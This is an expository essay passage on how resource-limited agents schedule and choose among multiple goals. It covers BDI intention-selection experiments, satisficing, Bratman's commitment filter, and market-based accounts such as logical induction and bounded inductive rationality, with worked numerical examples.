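When goals involve acting as well as thinking, the order of steps matters as much as each goal's share. In *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents*, Yao and Logan study belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents that pursue several goals at once by choosing, at each moment, which goal to advance by one step. Their example is a Mars rover that has to analyse a rock and send an image to Earth. Analysing the rock overwrites the memory that holds the image, and sending the image requires the rover to turn away from the rock. The rover can achieve both goals, but only if it takes the steps in a suitable order.

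Their scheduler simulates many random orders before each step. It favors steps that lead to more goals achieved and, among those, the fairest order, which they define as the one with the least variance in how long each goal takes from adoption to completion. They tested it on 50 sets of ten artificial goals. The table gives the average number of goals achieved out of ten, with the variance in brackets where they report it.

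| Method | Two plans for every subgoal | A 75% chance of only one plan |
|---|---|---|
| Finish each goal before starting the next | 10 (1,856) | 7.36 |
| Take equal turns | 2.82 | 2.12 |
| Delay goals that would cause known conflicts | 9.72 (373) | 8.52 (489) |
| Yao and Logan's scheduler | 10 (19) | 10 (28) |

Agents that gave their goals equal turns did worst by far. Yao and Logan also simulated a lift with ten passengers' requests, and the agent that took equal turns achieved an average of 1.1 of them, because the lift would move to one passenger's floor, then leave for another's before the first could board. Their scheduler and the agent that served one request at a time both achieved all ten, but waiting times varied much less with the scheduler (a variance of 28 instead of 123). In the artificial environment, the scheduler still achieved 9.1 goals out of ten when the environment changed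 at random about twice per step, while the agent that took equal turns achieved one.

Equal turns do less harm when goals compete only for thinking time, because work on one goal can't undo progress on another in this way. But the experiment shows that an agent can follow a rule that gives every goal regular attention and still achieve almost none of them.

The scheduler took 35 milliseconds to plan 150 actions for ten goals. It must plan again whenever the agent adopts a goal or the environment changes, so planning takes little time overall only while the list of goals is short and fairly stable. Yao and Logan assume that all goals are equally important, though they say that weights would be easy to add. Their scheduler can treat goals fairly once the agent has adopted them, but it doesn't choose which goals to adopt, so an open-ended agent has to make that choice first.

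Fairness can also reduce what an agent achieves when time is short. Kondrakunta and Cox, in *Autonomous Goal Selection Operation for Agent Based Architectures*, compared an agent that takes its oldest goal first with one that chooses goals by estimated score and time. Each goal was to build a tower of blocks, and a finished tower earned points equal to its height. Without a deadline, both agents built every tower. In one example with a deadline, the oldest-first agent scored 6 out of 14 and the other scored 7. The oldest-first agent never did better as long as the estimates were accurate.

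### Settling for enough and refusing new goals

Another approach is to spend less time on each goal. Herbert Simon proposed satisficing, in which an agent stops thinking once it finds a solution that meets a preset "aspiration level". Suppose a goal like A arrives every three hours, and successive hours of thought on it gain 8, 4, 2 and 1. An agent that pursues each goal to the end needs four hours per goal and falls further behind with each one. If it settles for a gain of 12, it needs only two hours per goal and keeps up.

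A satisficing agent doesn't need exchange rates between goals, since it measures each goal against that goal's own aspiration level. It gives up any gains beyond that level, and it also needs a time limit, because an impossible goal would never reach its level. These limits must be tight enough for the agent to keep up with new goals. If a goal arrives every half hour and each needs at least an hour of thought to gain anything, no aspiration level will let the agent make progress on all of them.

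Whoever sets the levels still decides how the goals trade off. Raising A's level from 12 to 14 takes a third hour, which gains 2 on A when it could have gained 5 on C. Russell and Subramanian observe that Simon's work helped describe how real agents behave but didn't lead to a general account of how they should behave. When new goals come from a known pool, the agent can use the reservation value as a level. An agent could also learn its levels from experience, as it can learn a policy for choosing computations, but only for goals like those it has already encountered.

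The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that intentions are useful to agents with limited time because they settle questions. Someone who has decided to spend the afternoon writing doesn't have to weigh every other way to spend it. In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed a design with a filter that discards new options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, unless an option is promising enough to override the filter. Goals that are otherwise compatible compete only for the agent's time, so the filter can't exclude any of them until the agent has committed that time.

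Suppose the agent has planned to split four hours evenly between A and B, for a gain of 21, when C turns up. Replanning would raise the gain to 23 if it took no time. If it takes an hour, the agent has three hours left and gains 8 + 6 + 5 = 19, so it should ignore C. It should replan only if C's first hour would gain more than 7.

Commitment therefore works without assuming that dividing time takes almost no time. It also keeps an agent from endlessly looking for a better goal and never starting. But the filter excludes some goals before the agent has thought about them. To apply the threshold of 7, the agent also needs a quick estimate of C's value, which is hardest to make for an unfamiliar goal.

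### Markets with endlessly many traders

Two theories of reasoning handle an infinite list of competitors with finite computing power. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Imaginary traders, each following a different strategy, buy and sell at these prices. The aim is to set prices so that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

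There are infinitely many such traders. One part of the algorithm keeps each trader within a budget, and another combines them all into a single trader so that each day's trades take only finite work to calculate. A third part sets prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ on day $n$, so it gains less than $1 in total. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm uses resources inefficiently and doesn't "think about what to think about".

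Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to decisions. Their agent faces a series of decisions, with rewards between 0 and 1, and has an infinite list of hypotheses about what to do. Each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. In each round's auction, a hypothesis bids its predicted reward or all its wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

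Suppose one option pays 0.6 for certain, and another pays the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1 but too hard to calculate. A hypothesis that predicts 1 for the digit loses about half a unit on average each time it wins the bidding. It soon runs out of wealth, and a hypothesis that correctly predicts 0.6 for the certain option outbids it.

Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that bad luck can't exclude it forever. In round $n$, hypothesis $i$ can receive

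$$\frac{1}{n\,i^{2}}.$$

The allowances for all the hypotheses total about $1.64/n$ in round $n$. This shrinks towards zero, so they distort fewer and fewer decisions. But for any one hypothesis, the total over all rounds is infinite. A hypothesis that keeps losing auctions keeps gaining wealth until it has enough to win, much as a waiting job gains priority. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every hypothesis that keeps predicting more than the agent expects gets infinitely many tests, and that the agent can keep rejecting it only if those tests go badly. The agent has to compute only finitely many hypotheses at any moment, because it can start the allowances one at a time.

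These guarantees hold only in the limit, and approaching it can take a very long time. Suppose the winning bid is always 0.5. A hypothesis that relies on its allowance can match this bid in round 4 if it is second on the list, in about round 50 if it is third, and only after about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds if it is tenth. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can determine how an agent should best use, for example, ten hours of computing on any given problem.

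The market would carry over to goals if they all earned the same reward. A good goal that the agent abandoned after a bad start would then get further trials as long as its predicted reward exceeded what the agent expected from its other goals. But hypotheses are rival ways to earn one reward, so the agent can detect a false prediction by comparing it with the reward received. When goals share no common scale, this check doesn't show which ones deserve time, because a goal can produce everything predicted in its own units and still not be worth pursuing. The agent would first have to convert each result into a common unit, and it has no exchange rate for doing so.

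Two other conditions of the theory cause trouble. It counts only the current round's reward, so a goal with a long setup phase would pay round after round and receive nothing. It also requires rewards to have an upper limit. Once a hypothesis has saved 1 unit, its wealth no longer restricts its bid, but without that limit, richer competitors could outbid it forever.

The allowance works without a market. Suppose the agent sets aside $1/t$ of step $t$ and divides that among its goals, with goal $k$ getting a share of $1/(k(k+1))$. Every goal's total then grows without limit, while the fraction of time the agent sets aside shrinks toward zero. Over a million steps, though, the agent sets aside only 14.4 steps, and goal 10 gets 0.13 of a step. Goal 10 would have to wait about $10^{477}$ steps to get ten. A permanent reserve of 5% would give it about 450 steps in the first million, but the agent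 would have to keep reserving that 5% for as long as it ran.
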